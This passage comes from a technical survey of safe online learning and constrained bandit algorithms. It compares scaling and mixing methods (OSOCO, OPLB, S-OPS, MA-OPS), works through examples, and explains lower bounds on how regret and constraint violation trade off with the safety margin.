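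The corner is in the optimistic set, so it becomes the candidate. The pessimistic set has to allow for a₂ = 1, so it contains only actions with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/4. The two methods respond as follows:

- Projection leads to (1/4, 0), the closest point of the pessimistic set. Its second coordinate is zero, so the reading contains no information about a₂. The sets don't change, the next candidate is the same corner, and the learner plays (1/4, 0) forever. It loses 1 unit of reward per round.
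- Scaling leads to (0.15, 0.10), which is one fifth of the candidate. The reward is also 0.25 in the first round, but the reading depends on a₂. As the learner rules out high values of a₂, the safe fraction rises from 1/5 to 1/3 when the upper bound on a₂ reaches 0, and approaches 1 as the bound approaches −1.

SO-PGD avoids this trap because it has already explored every direction before it starts projecting.

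### Where the factor 1/s comes from

The loss from scaling can be calculated as follows. Suppose the error bars hold, and let w̃ be the confidence width at the candidate x̃. Since x̃ is in the optimistic set, its highest plausible constraint value is at most b + 2w̃, as in optimistic play.

Both the estimate and the width are proportional to the length of the action. Multiplying x̃ by γ therefore multiplies its highest plausible constraint value by γ as well. The scaled action is certainly safe if γ(b + 2w̃) ≤ b. With several constraints, the smallest limit, s, gives the strictest condition. Hence the learner can always use a fraction of at least

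γ ≥ s/(s + 2w̃)

The width at the action actually played is w = γw̃. Rearranging the inequality gives

1 − γ ≤ 2w/s

If actions have length at most 1 and losses change by at most G per unit of distance, scaling down adds at most 2Gw/s to the loss in that round, where w is the width at the action the learner played. These widths sum to about d√T over a run, by the same argument that bounds the regret and violation of optimistic play, so scaling adds about (G/s)d√T to the total loss.

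A smaller margin can force the learner to retreat a larger fraction of the way from its candidate to the safe action. With a width of w̃ = 0.05, the learner keeps at least 71 per cent of the candidate when the margin is s = 0.25, but may keep only 20 per cent when s = 0.025.

The inner algorithm's regret adds to the regret from scaling. It is measured against the best action in each optimistic set, which does at least as well as the benchmark. With a suitable inner algorithm, this regret is also about d√T over all phases. Hutchinson and colleagues thus prove that, with high probability, OSOCO never violates the constraints and has regret of order d√T for a fixed margin.

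A suitable inner algorithm can be very slow to run. The optimistic set bulges outwards in directions the learner has rarely tried, so it is generally not convex, and gradient descent may fail on it. One option is Hedge, which draws at random from a finite list of points and lowers the probability of those with high losses. These points have to form a fine grid covering the set. For ten dimensions, 10,000 rounds and losses that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the formula for the grid allows for about 10³¹ points.

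Hutchinson and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs less computation. It enlarges the error bar by a factor of up to √d and gives it a shape that makes the optimistic set a union of 2d convex pieces. Gradient descent runs in every piece, and Hedge selects which piece's proposal to use. This requires 2d projections per round, or 20 in ten dimensions. The wider error bar raises the regret to d^(3/2)√T.

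OSOCO can also guarantee that the expected constraint value never exceeds the limit by tightening each limit by s/T and making the failure probability δ so small that rare failures can't push the expected value over the original limit. The tightening adds only a constant amount of regret over the whole run. This version also handles constraints redrawn at random each round, provided the learner knows an action that is safe on average and that action's average constraint value.

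### The same rate from a more general method

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, independently developed the same idea for a more general problem. Their constraint can be any function from a known class, and the learner needs a method for predicting constraint values from past readings. An inner algorithm proposes a probability distribution over actions in the optimistic set, and a map converts it into one over the pessimistic set. They measure how much loss the map adds per unit of uncertainty at the action the learner plays. If this ratio is bounded, the map can add a large loss only when the learner plays an action whose constraint value is very uncertain, and the learner gains information from that action.

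For linear constraints, the map is the same scaling as in OSOCO, and the ratio is at most a constant divided by b, the slack at the origin (the starting margin s). With linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo give an explicit algorithm based on gradient descent and prove regret of about (d/b)√T. The scaling also works if the learner sees the linear constraint value through a known increasing function, but the bound grows by a factor that depends on how much the function's slope varies.

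Sridharan and Yoo prove that suitable inner algorithms exist for many kinds of losses but construct one only for linear losses. OSOCO handles any convex losses with bounded slopes. The number of constraints multiplies Sridharan and Yoo's bound but appears only inside a logarithm in OSOCO's.

Sridharan and Yoo show that a learner that plays the inner algorithm's proposals without the map is playing optimistically, which leads to √T violation. Scaling turns that potential violation into regret, with up to G/s units of regret for each unit of violation in the bound.

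### What the change of method is worth

The running example, where the best feasible action is x = 1/2, can be used to compare the methods. The known safe action is x = 0, so s = 1/4. Suppose again that the estimate of a is exactly right in every round, and let its error bar be 1 divided by the square root of the sum of squared actions. Near x = 1/2, the error bar is about 1/√t wide, as it was for the optimistic learner.

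An explore-first learner can play x = 1/4 from the start, since it knows that a is at most 1. Each exploration round adds 1/4 to its regret. For T = 10,000, it does best to explore for about 1,700 rounds, which adds 425. The error bar on a is then 0.097, so the largest certainly safe action is 0.25/0.597 ≈ 0.419. Each of the remaining 8,300 rounds adds 0.081, for a total regret of about 1,100.

Suppose the learner uses scaling, updates its sets every round, and always receives the optimistic edge as its candidate. Scaling moves the candidate to the pessimistic edge. The learner starts at x = 1/4 and stays there for 64 rounds, until the error bar is small enough to rule out a = 1. It then plays 0.28 in round 100, 0.38 in round 400 and 0.48 in round 10,000. Its shortfall is eventually close to 2/√t per round, which adds up to about 4√T. The actual total over 10,000 rounds is about 420, and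 the learner never violates the constraint.

| Rounds | Regret, exploring first | Regret, scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 420 |
| 100,000 | 5,800 | 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 28,500 | 4,100 |

On the same problem over 10,000 rounds, the optimistic learner had regret of about −392 and a total violation of 196. Satisfying the constraint in every round therefore reduces total reward by roughly 800 units here, or 0.08 per round, where the best safe action earns 0.5.

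These figures describe an idealised learner, and OSOCO's theorem guarantees far less. With noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05, the scaling term of its regret bound is alone about 90,000 at 10,000 rounds, while a learner that always plays x = 0 has regret of only 5,000. The bound is smaller than that learner's regret only after several million rounds. It shows how regret grows in the long run but predicts regret poorly for runs of ordinary length.

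In simulations, Hutchinson and colleagues compared OSOCO with SO-PGD and with drift-plus-penalty, an algorithm that allows violations and penalises them more heavily as they accumulate. They ran 30 trials on a two-dimensional problem with quadratic losses. Drift-plus-penalty had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially. When they tuned it to keep violations very small, its regret became large. OSOCO had the next lowest regret, ahead of SO-PGD, and never exceeded the fixed limit. The problem was easy for a cautious learner because the noise was small and the starting margin was 0.8 in a disc of radius 1.

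SO-PGD and OSOCO solve the same problem under the same assumptions, so for linear constraints the gap between T^(2/3) and √T came from the separate exploration phase and is not inherent to the problem. Over a million rounds, the gap is a factor of 10, ignoring constants. The OSOCO bound and the bound of Sridharan and Yoo both still contain the factor 1/s, and only lower bounds can show whether it is necessary.

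### Mixing in a safe policy

A learner can't scale down a treatment or policy that comes in only one form. It can instead choose that option with, say, 70 per cent probability and the known safe one otherwise. If the constraint applies in expectation over this random choice, randomizing has the same effect as scaling.

Let the known safe policy have an expected cost of at most c₀, so that s = b − c₀. Let U be the highest plausible expected cost of a candidate policy. If U is at most b, the learner can use the candidate as it is. Otherwise it follows the candidate with probability γ and the safe policy with probability 1 − γ. The highest plausible cost of the mixture is γU + (1 − γ)c₀. Setting this equal to b gives

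γ = (b − c₀)/(U − c₀) = s/(U − c₀)

With several constraints, the learner computes γ for each and uses the smallest. In an example with one constraint, the limit is 0.5 and the safe treatment's cost is 0.3. A candidate with an estimated cost of 0.5 and a confidence width of 0.1 has U = 0.6, so the learner can use it with probability γ = (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3), or two thirds. If the candidate comes from the optimistic set, U is at most b + 2w̃, where w̃ is the candidate's confidence width, so γ is at least s/(s + 2w̃). This is the same bound as for scaling an action.

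Stradi and colleagues designed S-OPS as the per-round counterpart of SV-OPS. It uses this mixture in Markov decision processes. It computes a candidate policy from the optimistic set, then chooses randomly between that policy and the known safe policy for the episode, with the probabilities above. As in other work with lotteries, the constraint applies to the expected cost before this draw.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, use mixtures differently. Their algorithm, OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit), picks the lottery with the highest optimistic reward from all those that are certainly safe (the pessimistic set). The best lottery may not be in that set, which is the same problem that Safe-LUCB addresses by exploring first.

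OPLB solves this problem by using a larger optimism bonus for rewards. The pessimistic set always contains a mixture that plays the best lottery with probability γ = s/(s + 2w̃) and the safe action otherwise. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, this mixture earns at most 1 − γ = 2γw̃/s less than the best lottery. OPLB therefore multiplies the usual bonus for uncertainty about rewards by 1 + 2/s. The usual part of the bonus covers errors in the estimated reward, and the added part covers the reward lost by mixing. The mixture's optimistic reward is then at least the true reward of the best lottery, so the usual regret argument applies again.

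The resulting regret is about (d/s)√T. For K separate actions, Pacchiano and colleagues give a simpler algorithm, OPB, with regret of about √(KT)/s. Treating the K actions as a K-dimensional linear problem would give a bound √K times larger. OPB is also easy to compute, because with m constraints some optimal lottery uses at most m + 1 actions. With one constraint, the learner never needs to mix more than two actions.

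A drawback of OPLB is that it multiplies the bonus by 1 + 2/s in every round, even when the constraint has little effect on the best choice. ROFUL shrinks an action only as much as the current uncertainty requires, and its designers report that it performs better than the larger-bonus approach when constraints are less restrictive.

OPLB and OPB also require the cost of the safe action to set the bonus. If the learner knows only that the action is safe with some margin, Pacchiano and colleagues suggest playing it repeatedly until the readings give a usable estimate of s. This initial phase is longer when the margin is smaller, because the learner has to distinguish the margin from zero using noisy readings.

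## Can any learner keep both regret and violation below √T?

Chen and colleagues prove that every algorithm for safe linear bandits has expected regret or expected total violation of at least order √T on some problem. A learner can make either one very small, but then the other grows like √T.

The theorem holds even for well-separated problems, on which an optimistic learner that knew the constraints would have only about log²T regret. In the proof, every wrong corner earns at least 1/8 less than the best action or exceeds a limit by at least 1/8, however long the run.

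### The proof

The proof uses the running example, in which the learner earns x and must keep ax ≤ 1/4. The value of a is now (1+κ)/2 or (1−κ)/2, for some κ below 1/4, and the learner may even know that these are the only possibilities. Rewards and constraint readings have normal noise with standard deviation 1.

The best feasible action is 1/(2(1+κ)) if a is high and 1/(2(1−κ)) if a is low. The other corners are x = 0, which earns at least 0.4 less, and x = 1, which exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. The rest of the argument has four steps:

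1. The point halfway between the two best actions is m = 1/(2(1−κ²)). If a is high, any action at or above m exceeds the limit by at least κ/4. If a is low, any action below m earns at least κ/2 less than the best one.
2. Only the constraint readings contain information about a. At action x, their means differ by κx between the two cases, which is at most κ. The average of T readings has a standard error of 1/√T, so the learner cannot reliably tell the cases apart before about κ⁻² rounds. Playing near x = 1/2 would take four times as long as playing x = 1.
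3. Set κ = 1/√T. Let p be the probability that the learner plays at or above m in at least half of the rounds when a is high. Let q be the probability that it plays below m in more than half of the rounds when a is low. If p and q were both near zero, the learner's actions would reveal the value of a, which the data cannot do. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a general limit on how well data can separate two hypotheses, gives p + q ≥ ½e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.30.
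4. The expected violation when a is high is at least p · (T/2) · (κ/4) = p√T/8. The expected regret when a is low is at least q · (T/2) · (κ/2) = q√T/4.

Let R and V be the learner's expected regret and expected violation, each taken in whichever of the two cases makes it larger. Combining the last two steps gives

R + 2V ≥ 0.075√T

A learner with no violation therefore has regret of at least 0.075√T, and the larger of R and V is at least 0.025√T. Chen and colleagues round down further and state a bound of √T/64, or about 0.016√T, for runs of at least 16 rounds. The proof sketch in the body of their paper gives a loss per round of 2κ in both cases, which is too high. The values κ/4 and κ/2 come from their full proof.

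For T = 10,000, the two values of a are 0.505 and 0.495. Even after 10,000 readings at x = 1, the best possible test would pick the wrong one about 31 per cent of the time. The bound guarantees only that regret or violation reaches 2.5. This is far below the idealised results for the running example, where, over the same number of rounds, the optimistic learner had a total violation of 196 and the learner that scaled its actions down had regret of about 420. The theorem shows how fast the larger of regret and violation must grow, but gives little information about its size in a run of ordinary length.

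Three details affect how widely the result applies:

- The proof counts only shortfalls as regret. Ordinary regret also subtracts surpluses, but here a surplus requires a violation, and each unit of violation earns at most 8/3 units of reward. The theorem therefore also holds for ordinary regret, with a smaller constant.
- If a learner guarantees per-round feasibility with probability 1 − δ, then p is at most δ, because playing at or above m when a is high breaks the constraint. Its regret is then at least (0.30 − δ)√T/4.
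- The hard pair of problems depends on T. With κ fixed, a learner choosing between just two values of a would eventually identify the right one. For a longer run, the proof uses a closer pair.

### Why separation does not help

Lower bounds of order √T are common in bandit theory, but they usually rely on a different difficulty. In the standard construction, two actions have mean rewards that differ by about 1/√T, so the learner cannot tell in T rounds which is better. If the difference stays fixed as T grows, the bound no longer applies and logarithmic regret becomes possible.

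Wei and colleagues use the standard construction to derive lower bounds of order √T on both regret and violation in Markov decision processes. In most states of their example, the learner has 2^(d−1) actions with nearly equal chances of leading to a rewarding state, and only the best of these actions is safe.

The regret bound doesn't depend on the constraint, since it already holds for the same problem without one. But the proof of the violation bound has a gap. It accounts only for what the learner can infer from rewards and transitions, and the learner also observes costs. Every unsafe action has cost 1 and the safe one has cost 0, so the learner could find the safe action by trying each one a few times. For a fixed d, the number of episodes this takes does not grow with T.

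In the problem of Chen and colleagues, the learner soon discovers that x = 0 earns too little and x = 1 is unsafe, but it cannot locate the boundary between safe and unsafe actions more precisely than about 1/√T. In every round, the remaining error leads to either lost reward or violation. If the learner knew the exact positions of the corners, both regret and violation could fall to about log²T.

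Chen and colleagues also identify cases where the learner doesn't need such precision:

- **A finite list of actions.** The version of DOSLB for this setting keeps both regret and total violation to about log²T.
- **Constraint coefficients on a known grid.** For example, a coefficient may record whether a drug binds to a receptor, so it can only be 0 or 1. They argue that a small change to DOSLB again makes both quantities grow like log²T.
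- **A tolerance.** If only the part of each excess above some fixed ε counts, DOSLB's total violation also grows like log²T. The algorithm doesn't need to know ε.

In the running example, the optimistic learner's excess falls to 0.05 by round 400, so with a tolerance of 0.05, a fifth of the limit, the violation that counts stops growing at about 16. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the unavoidable violations in its hard problems are only about 1/√T per round, which is below any fixed tolerance once T is large.

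### What the theorem allows

The theorem rules out only learners that keep both regret and violation below √T. It permits log²T regret with √T violation, which DOSLB achieves on well-separated problems that meet its other conditions. It also permits zero violation with √T regret, which ROFUL achieves with a known safe action and a fixed margin. The theorem explains why a better cautious algorithm could not remove the √T term from ROFUL's regret.

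On these problems, the strict guarantee therefore raises the growth rate of regret from log²T to √T. Ignoring constants, this increases regret from 191 to 1,000 after a million rounds, and from 339 to 10,000 after a hundred million.

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations of their two-dimensional example. The cautious algorithm, Safe-LTS, randomly perturbs its reward estimates and plays only actions that are certainly safe. Over 10,000 rounds, it never violated the constraint, but its regret averaged more than 7,000, when the best action would have earned 20,000. DOSLB had negative regret and a total violation of about 800.

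The difference in rates cannot explain most of that gap. At 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log²T is 85, so the constants matter far more. Safe-LTS was still playing well inside the limit of 0.5, with an average slack of about 0.3. The comparison also covers only one cautious algorithm on one problem.

### Minimum revenue instead of a maximum cost

A second lower bound comes from a problem in which the constraint sets a minimum. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film platform. Users choose a category, the platform recommends a film from one of several providers, and each provider must earn a minimum average revenue across all categories. For each category, the learner sets the probability of picking each provider, and the constraint applies to expected revenue.

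They prove that for every learner and every run of at least 16 rounds, there is a problem on which the learner's expected regret and total violation add up to at least √T/(40e²), or about √T/300. Up to a factor of two, this is the same as a lower bound on the larger of the two.

The construction nearly mirrors the one by Chen and colleagues. One provider earns money in only one category. If the platform always recommended it there, it would earn (1+ε)/2 or (1−ε)/2 per round, and its required minimum is 1/4. Another provider would earn 1 in that category, so the platform should recommend the first provider just often enough to meet the minimum. The right probability is 1/(2(1+ε)) or 1/(2(1−ε)), the same formula as for the best action x. Because the constraint is now a floor, recommending the first provider more often is the cautious choice.

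The two theorems therefore describe the same obstacle. The second adds that the obstacle remains even with a finite list of actions if the learner can choose lotteries over them and the constraint applies to the lottery's average, because the learner must then find the right probability in a continuous range.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues also give two algorithms that reach opposite ends of the trade-off. Both solve a linear program in every round, using optimistic estimates of the rewards. They differ in how they treat the constraints:

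- OLP is optimistic about the constraints too. Its regret grows like log²T and its violation like √T.
- OPLP is pessimistic about the constraints whenever some lottery is certain to satisfy them, and otherwise does the same as OLP. Its regret grows like √T and its violation like log²T. It needs no known safe action, but it does need a positive largest margin ρ.

If no provider's minimum is binding at the optimum, both algorithms achieve log²T regret and log²T violation. This fits the explanation above, because the learner has no boundary to locate. In simulations of 50,000 rounds with a binding constraint, regret and violation grew at the rates given in the theorems.

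Together with the cautious algorithms that start from a known safe action, this gives three combinations on well-separated problems:

| Approach | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about constraints (DOSLB, OLP) | log²T | √T |
| Pessimistic when possible, no known safe action (OPLP) | √T | log²T |
| Always within the pessimistic set, known safe action (ROFUL) | √T | 0 |

The regret in the first row is close to the best possible. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that, on their base problem, any learner that also performs reasonably on a slightly altered version has regret of at least order log T. In one category, the best provider earns 2 and another earns 1. The learner has to recommend the weaker provider about log T times to check that it isn't the better one.

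Earlier work on the same problem without categories achieved constant regret. The minimum revenues in that setting forced the learner to use every provider in a fixed share of rounds, so it learned about all of them without extra regret. With several categories, the best policy may never use some providers in some categories, so the learner has to incur extra regret to find out how they perform there.

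### Why the difference in rates disappears with adversarial losses

If an adversary chooses the losses, no learner can avoid regret of order √T, even one that knows the constraint and may violate it freely. In the running example with a = 1/2, suppose that in each round a fair coin flip sets the loss to x or −x. Every action, feasible or not, then has an expected loss of zero, so the learner's expected total loss is zero.

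The benchmark does better because it is the best fixed action in hindsight. It is x = 1/2 if the coin produced more rounds with loss −x, and x = 0 otherwise. The imbalance between the two outcomes is typically of order √T, so the benchmark gains about 0.2√T in total on average. Every learner therefore has expected regret of about 0.2√T on this problem, even if it violates the constraint.

OSOCO, which scales optimistic candidates back until they are safe, achieves √T regret without violating the constraint. So if the learner knows a safe action with a fixed margin, never violating the constraint does not change how worst-case regret over losses grows with T. Any extra regret must come from the factors that multiply √T, such as the d/s in the bounds for cautious algorithms.

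## How much extra regret does zero violation force?

A learner that may violate the constraint by about √T in total can have regret of about √T, whatever the margins are. If the learner must never violate the constraint, its regret is larger in the worst case by a factor of about 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest margin. It also has a one-time additional regret of about 1/(sρ), where s is the starting margin. Zuo and Stradi prove that no learner can avoid either increase when there are finitely many actions and states, and they give an algorithm that does no worse, up to logarithmic factors.

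Their result is the latest of four lower bounds. In all four, the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, or a policy in a Markov decision process, and the constraint limits the expected cost of that choice.

| Source | Regret is at least of order | Learners covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | max(√(KT), 1/s²) | No violation, K actions, noisy rewards |
| Stradi and colleagues | √T/ρ | Total violation that grows more slowly than √T |
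| Genalti and colleagues | Δ√T/ρ + √(ωT) | No violation, losses limited by Δ and ω |
| Zuo and Stradi | √T/ρ + 1/(sρ) | No violation |

### An early bound that left a gap

Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound on regret is the larger of √(KT), which also applies to bandits without constraints, and 1/s², which depends on the margin s but not on T. In a long run √(KT) is larger, so the lower bound no longer depends on the margin. The upper bound for their own algorithm, OPB, is √(KT)/s, which depends on the margin however long the run is. With two actions, s = 0.1 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 1,400 and the upper bound about 14,000, ignoring constants.

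The second term also has conditions. Zuo and Stradi explain that the later journal version multiplies 1/s² by 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the mean reward of the known safe action, and requires a sufficiently long run. The extra factor makes sense because a learner loses little by playing a safe action whose mean reward is close to the maximum of 1. The hard problems used to derive this term have s = ρ, so they don't cover a learner that starts with a small margin when a larger one is available.

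Pacchiano and colleagues also tested the effect of the margin in simulations with four actions. The actions had mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first was known to be safe. OPB's regret rose as they lowered the cost limit in stages to 0.2. The fourth action was the best feasible choice throughout, so the benchmark did not change. But lowering the limit reduces both the starting margin and the slack of the best action, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

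### Two problems that force √T/ρ

Stradi and colleagues showed that the margin does multiply √T. Their proof compares two problems that the learner cannot tell apart. The version of the proof below uses rounder numbers.

The learner has two actions and knows their losses. The safe action has a loss of 1 and an expected cost that is ρ below the limit. The other action has zero loss, and its expected cost is exactly at the limit in the first problem and ε = 1/√T above it in the second. Cost readings have normal noise with standard deviation 1. In this example, T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, so ε = 0.01.

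1. Let q be the probability that the learner's lottery gives to the safe action. In the second problem, the lottery's expected cost exceeds the limit by ε(1 − q) − ρq. The lottery is therefore feasible only if q is at least ε/(ε + ρ) = 0.01/0.11, or about 9 per cent.
2. A learner that is safe in every round of the second problem must therefore give the safe action a total weight of at least 909 rounds. This causes no regret there, because the best feasible lottery does the same.
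3. In the first problem, the best choice is to play the zero-loss action every time. The same 909 rounds of caution now cost 1 each, so the regret is 909.
4. The learner cannot reserve its caution for the second problem. The costs differ by 1/√T, as in the proof by Chen and colleagues, so the best test again picks the wrong problem about 31 per cent of the time. It follows that the probability of any behaviour differs by at most 0.38 between the two problems. If the learner is safe with probability 0.95 in the second problem, it has regret of at least 909 in the first with probability at least 0.57.

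For any ρ of at least 1/√T, the forced weight Tε/(ε + ρ) is at least √T/(2ρ), which gives the rate in the theorem.

A learner that always plays the zero-loss action has no regret in the first problem. In the second, it exceeds the limit by 0.01 in every round, for a total violation of 100, which is √T. Ruling out this possible violation adds 909 units of regret, or about 1/ρ units of regret per unit of violation.

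The formal proof uses costs of 0 or 1, a loss difference of 1/2 and a smaller ε. For the same T and ρ, it guarantees regret of about 44 with probability close to 3/4. The difference between 44 and 909 comes from these choices and from rounding in the proof. Both figures depend on T and ρ in the same way.

The argument also covers learners that violate the constraint slightly. If the total violation in the second problem is V, adding up the excesses shows that the safe action must have total weight at least (Tε − V)/(ε + ρ). Since Tε = √T, a V that grows more slowly than √T does not change the rate. The theorem therefore applies even to algorithms that keep total violation below a constant. In the example, the bound falls to zero when V = 100. The published proof states the requirement on the safe action separately for each round. A limit on total violation does not imply this, but summing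 over rounds fixes the step.

The losses in both problems are fixed, so the bound holds without an adversary. It also applies to the noisy rewards that Pacchiano and colleagues study, and raises their lower bound from √T to √T/ρ. When s = ρ, it depends on T and the margin in the same way as OPB's regret.

The earlier √T lower bound by Chen and colleagues does not show this factor because the largest margin in its hard problems is 1/4, so 1/ρ is only a constant factor of 4.

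### When the safe action is nearly as good

In the example, each cautious round adds 1 to the regret because the safe action loses 1 more than the benchmark. If it lost only 0.1 more, the same 909 rounds would add about 91. Similarly, a hospital loses little by falling back on its standard treatment if that treatment works almost as well as the best one.

Genalti and colleagues make the lower bound depend on this difference. They describe a sequence of losses by two numbers between 0 and 1:

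- Δ limits the gap between the known safe lottery and the benchmark. The average squared difference between their losses is at most Δ².
- ω limits the benchmark's average loss per round.

They prove that the worst-case expected regret over loss sequences within these limits is at least of order Δ√T/ρ + √(ωT). The first term is the regret due to safety, and the second is the usual regret from finding a good action with bandit feedback. The theorem applies when the run lasts at least 112 rounds, ω is at most 1/2, and ωT, the total loss that ω allows the benchmark, is at least about 5.5 + log T.

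The theorem is stated for every randomised algorithm, but its proof assumes that the learner satisfies the constraint in every round. This assumption is necessary because COLB, which may violate the constraint, has a regret bound with no safety term.

Their algorithm for per-round feasibility, SOLB, mixes COLB's choice with the known safe lottery. Its regret bound is about KΔ√T/ρ + √(KωT)/ρ. The first term matches the lower bound's dependence on Δ, ρ and T. The second has an extra factor of 1/ρ. Genalti and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis or algorithm could remove this factor.

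The upper bound has two limitations. The main analysis assumes that the learner knows the lottery with the largest margin and its exact costs, so s = ρ from the start. The proof also contains a term of about 55,000K/ρ⁶ times a logarithm, which the theorem omits because it barely grows with T. With ρ = 0.1, this term exceeds 55 billion per action, so the guarantee is informative only for extremely long runs.

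### Why a small starting margin adds 1/(sρ)

The bounds so far do not cover the case where a learner starts with a small margin although a much larger one exists. Zuo and Stradi treat the two margins separately. Their theorem concerns learners whose probability of any violation is at most δ ≤ 1/16 on every problem with margins s and ρ. If ρ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(sρ), then for each such learner there is a problem with three actions and one constraint on which, with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, regret is at least of order √T/ρ + 1/(sρ).

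For the first term, they add a third action to the pair of problems above, so that the known safe action can have margin s while another action has margin ρ. Each of these two actions has the same cost in both problems, so √T/ρ is a lower bound even for a learner that knows from the start which action has the largest margin.

The second term comes from a new pair of problems. The known safe action has a loss of 1 and a margin of s. Two other actions, A and B, have zero loss. One is below the limit by ρ and the other is above it by 2ρ, but the learner does not know which.

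With a limit of 0.5, s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the known action costs 0.49. A and B cost 0.4 and 0.7 in one order or the other. A learner that knew the order would play the cheaper one for ever, with no regret. Until it has evidence, its lottery has to be safe in both cases. The best it can do is to split its experiments evenly between A and B, which have an average cost of 0.55. If p is the total probability of experimenting, the lottery is feasible when

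0.05p ≤ 0.01(1 − p)

so p is at most 1/6. In general the limit is 2s/(ρ + 2s), or about 2s/ρ when s is much smaller than ρ. In every other round the learner has to play the known action and lose 1.

The costs of A in the two problems differ by 3ρ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² readings to tell which problem it faces. It can take a reading in a fraction of rounds on the order of s/ρ, so collecting them all takes on the order of 1/(sρ) rounds. Here, the learner needs about 100 readings and can take one every ten rounds, so it needs about 1,000 rounds.

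That figure ignores constants and overstates the difficulty of this pair. Telling a mean of 0.4 from a mean of 0.7 with a 5 per cent error rate takes only about 27 readings, which the learner can collect in about 160 rounds. The theorem's proven constant is far smaller still, so it guarantees regret of only about 1 for these margins. The formula is useful mainly for comparing margins. If s is ten times smaller, safe exploration takes about ten times as long.

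The 1/(sρ) term does not grow with T. It is larger than √T/ρ only in runs shorter than 1/s² rounds, which is 10,000 rounds when s = 0.01.

The new term, 1/(sρ), equals the 1/s² of Pacchiano and colleagues when s = ρ. But when s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the new term is 1,000 and theirs is 10,000. A learner can avoid the larger term by first looking for a safer fallback.

### How MA-OPS finds a safer baseline

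S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, mixes an optimistic policy with a known safe policy, the baseline, which stays fixed throughout. Its original regret bound grows like √T/s² when s is below 1. Zuo and Stradi first improve this to √T/s by analyzing the same algorithm more closely.

Let λ be the probability of playing the baseline, and e the amount by which the candidate policy might exceed the limit. The mixing rule implies

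λ ≤ (1 − λ)e/s

The factor 1 − λ is the probability that the learner plays the candidate and learns from it. The original analysis replaced this factor with its smallest value, which introduced a second factor of 1/s. Keeping 1 − λ links the regret caused by caution to the information the learner gains, as in the analysis of OSOCO.

Even √T/s is much larger than √T/ρ if s is much smaller than ρ. MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search) removes this difference by improving the baseline first. Its search ignores losses and looks only for a policy with a large margin:

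1. Using the lowest plausible costs, it finds the policy with the largest plausible margin. This margin is an optimistic estimate of ρ, so it is at least ρ as long as the error bars hold.
2. If s is at least half of this estimate, the search ends and the learner keeps its original baseline.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the smallest plausible margin of the policy it has found. If this is at least half of the optimistic estimate, the policy becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
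4. If neither test succeeds, the learner mixes the policy with the original baseline so that the expected cost is certainly within the limit. It draws from this mixture every episode until it has played the new policy once. It then updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

After the search, MA-OPS runs S-OPS with the selected baseline, whose guaranteed margin is at least ρ/2. The learner never needs to know ρ.

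For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and the original baseline costs 0.49, so s = 0.01. One candidate has a true cost of 0.4, which gives the largest margin, ρ = 0.1. Suppose the learner always estimates this cost exactly and only the error bar changes. With an error bar of 0.3, the candidate could cost as much as 0.7, so the learner can play it in only about 5 per cent of episodes. With an error bar of 0.2, the share is 9 per cent. With an error bar of 0.1, the candidate is certain to cost no more than 0.5, so the learner can play it in every episode.

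The search ends when the error bar reaches 0.033. The candidate's margin is then between 0.067 and 0.133, so the lower bound is half the upper bound. The learner now has a baseline with a guaranteed margin of 0.067, up from 0.01. If a later policy might have a cost of 0.55, the learner can play it in 57 per cent of episodes instead of the 17 per cent the original baseline allowed.

While the search continues, every policy the learner tries has a gap of more than ρ/2 between its largest and smallest plausible margins, so over n tries the gaps add up to more than nρ/2. They also add up to at most about √n, because confidence widths shrink as the learner gathers data. The search therefore lasts at most about 1/ρ² tries, and the gaps over the whole search add up to at most about 1/ρ.

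Before each try, the learner plays the original baseline for an average of at most gap/s episodes. Summing over all tries gives about 1/(sρ) baseline episodes. With s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the learner makes about 100 tries and plays about 1,000 baseline episodes. Assuming the longest possible wait before every try would give 10,000 baseline episodes.

The total regret of MA-OPS is about √T/ρ + 1/(sρ), which matches the lower bound's dependence on T, s and ρ up to logarithms. The next table shows the main terms for s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states and actions.

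| Rounds | Violation of about √T allowed | No violation, MA-OPS | No violation, S-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 101,000 | 1,000,000 |

In a Markov decision process with episodes of L steps, the fair measure of the margin ρ is its per-step value, ρ/L. The leading term of the MA-OPS bound is L/ρ times the regret bound of SV-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues that allows √T violation. This factor is at least 1 because ρ cannot exceed L. If the safest policy stays below the limit by an average of 0.1 per step, the factor is 10.

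The upper and lower bounds match only in T, s and ρ, because the lower bound uses problems with a single decision and three actions. With L steps per episode, X states and A actions, the one-off term in the upper bound is L²X³A/(sρ). This term is 8 million for 5 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, s = 0.1 and ρ = 1. Each episode adds at most 5 to the regret, so the upper bound is informative only after about 1.6 million episodes, even ignoring logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi report no simulations, so it is unclear how long the search takes in practice.

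MA-OPS also discards the cost readings from episodes in which it plays the baseline. This simplifies the proof but can waste information. If s is small only because the hospital has poor records of a mild treatment, those readings could reveal the treatment's true margin.

### Convex action sets

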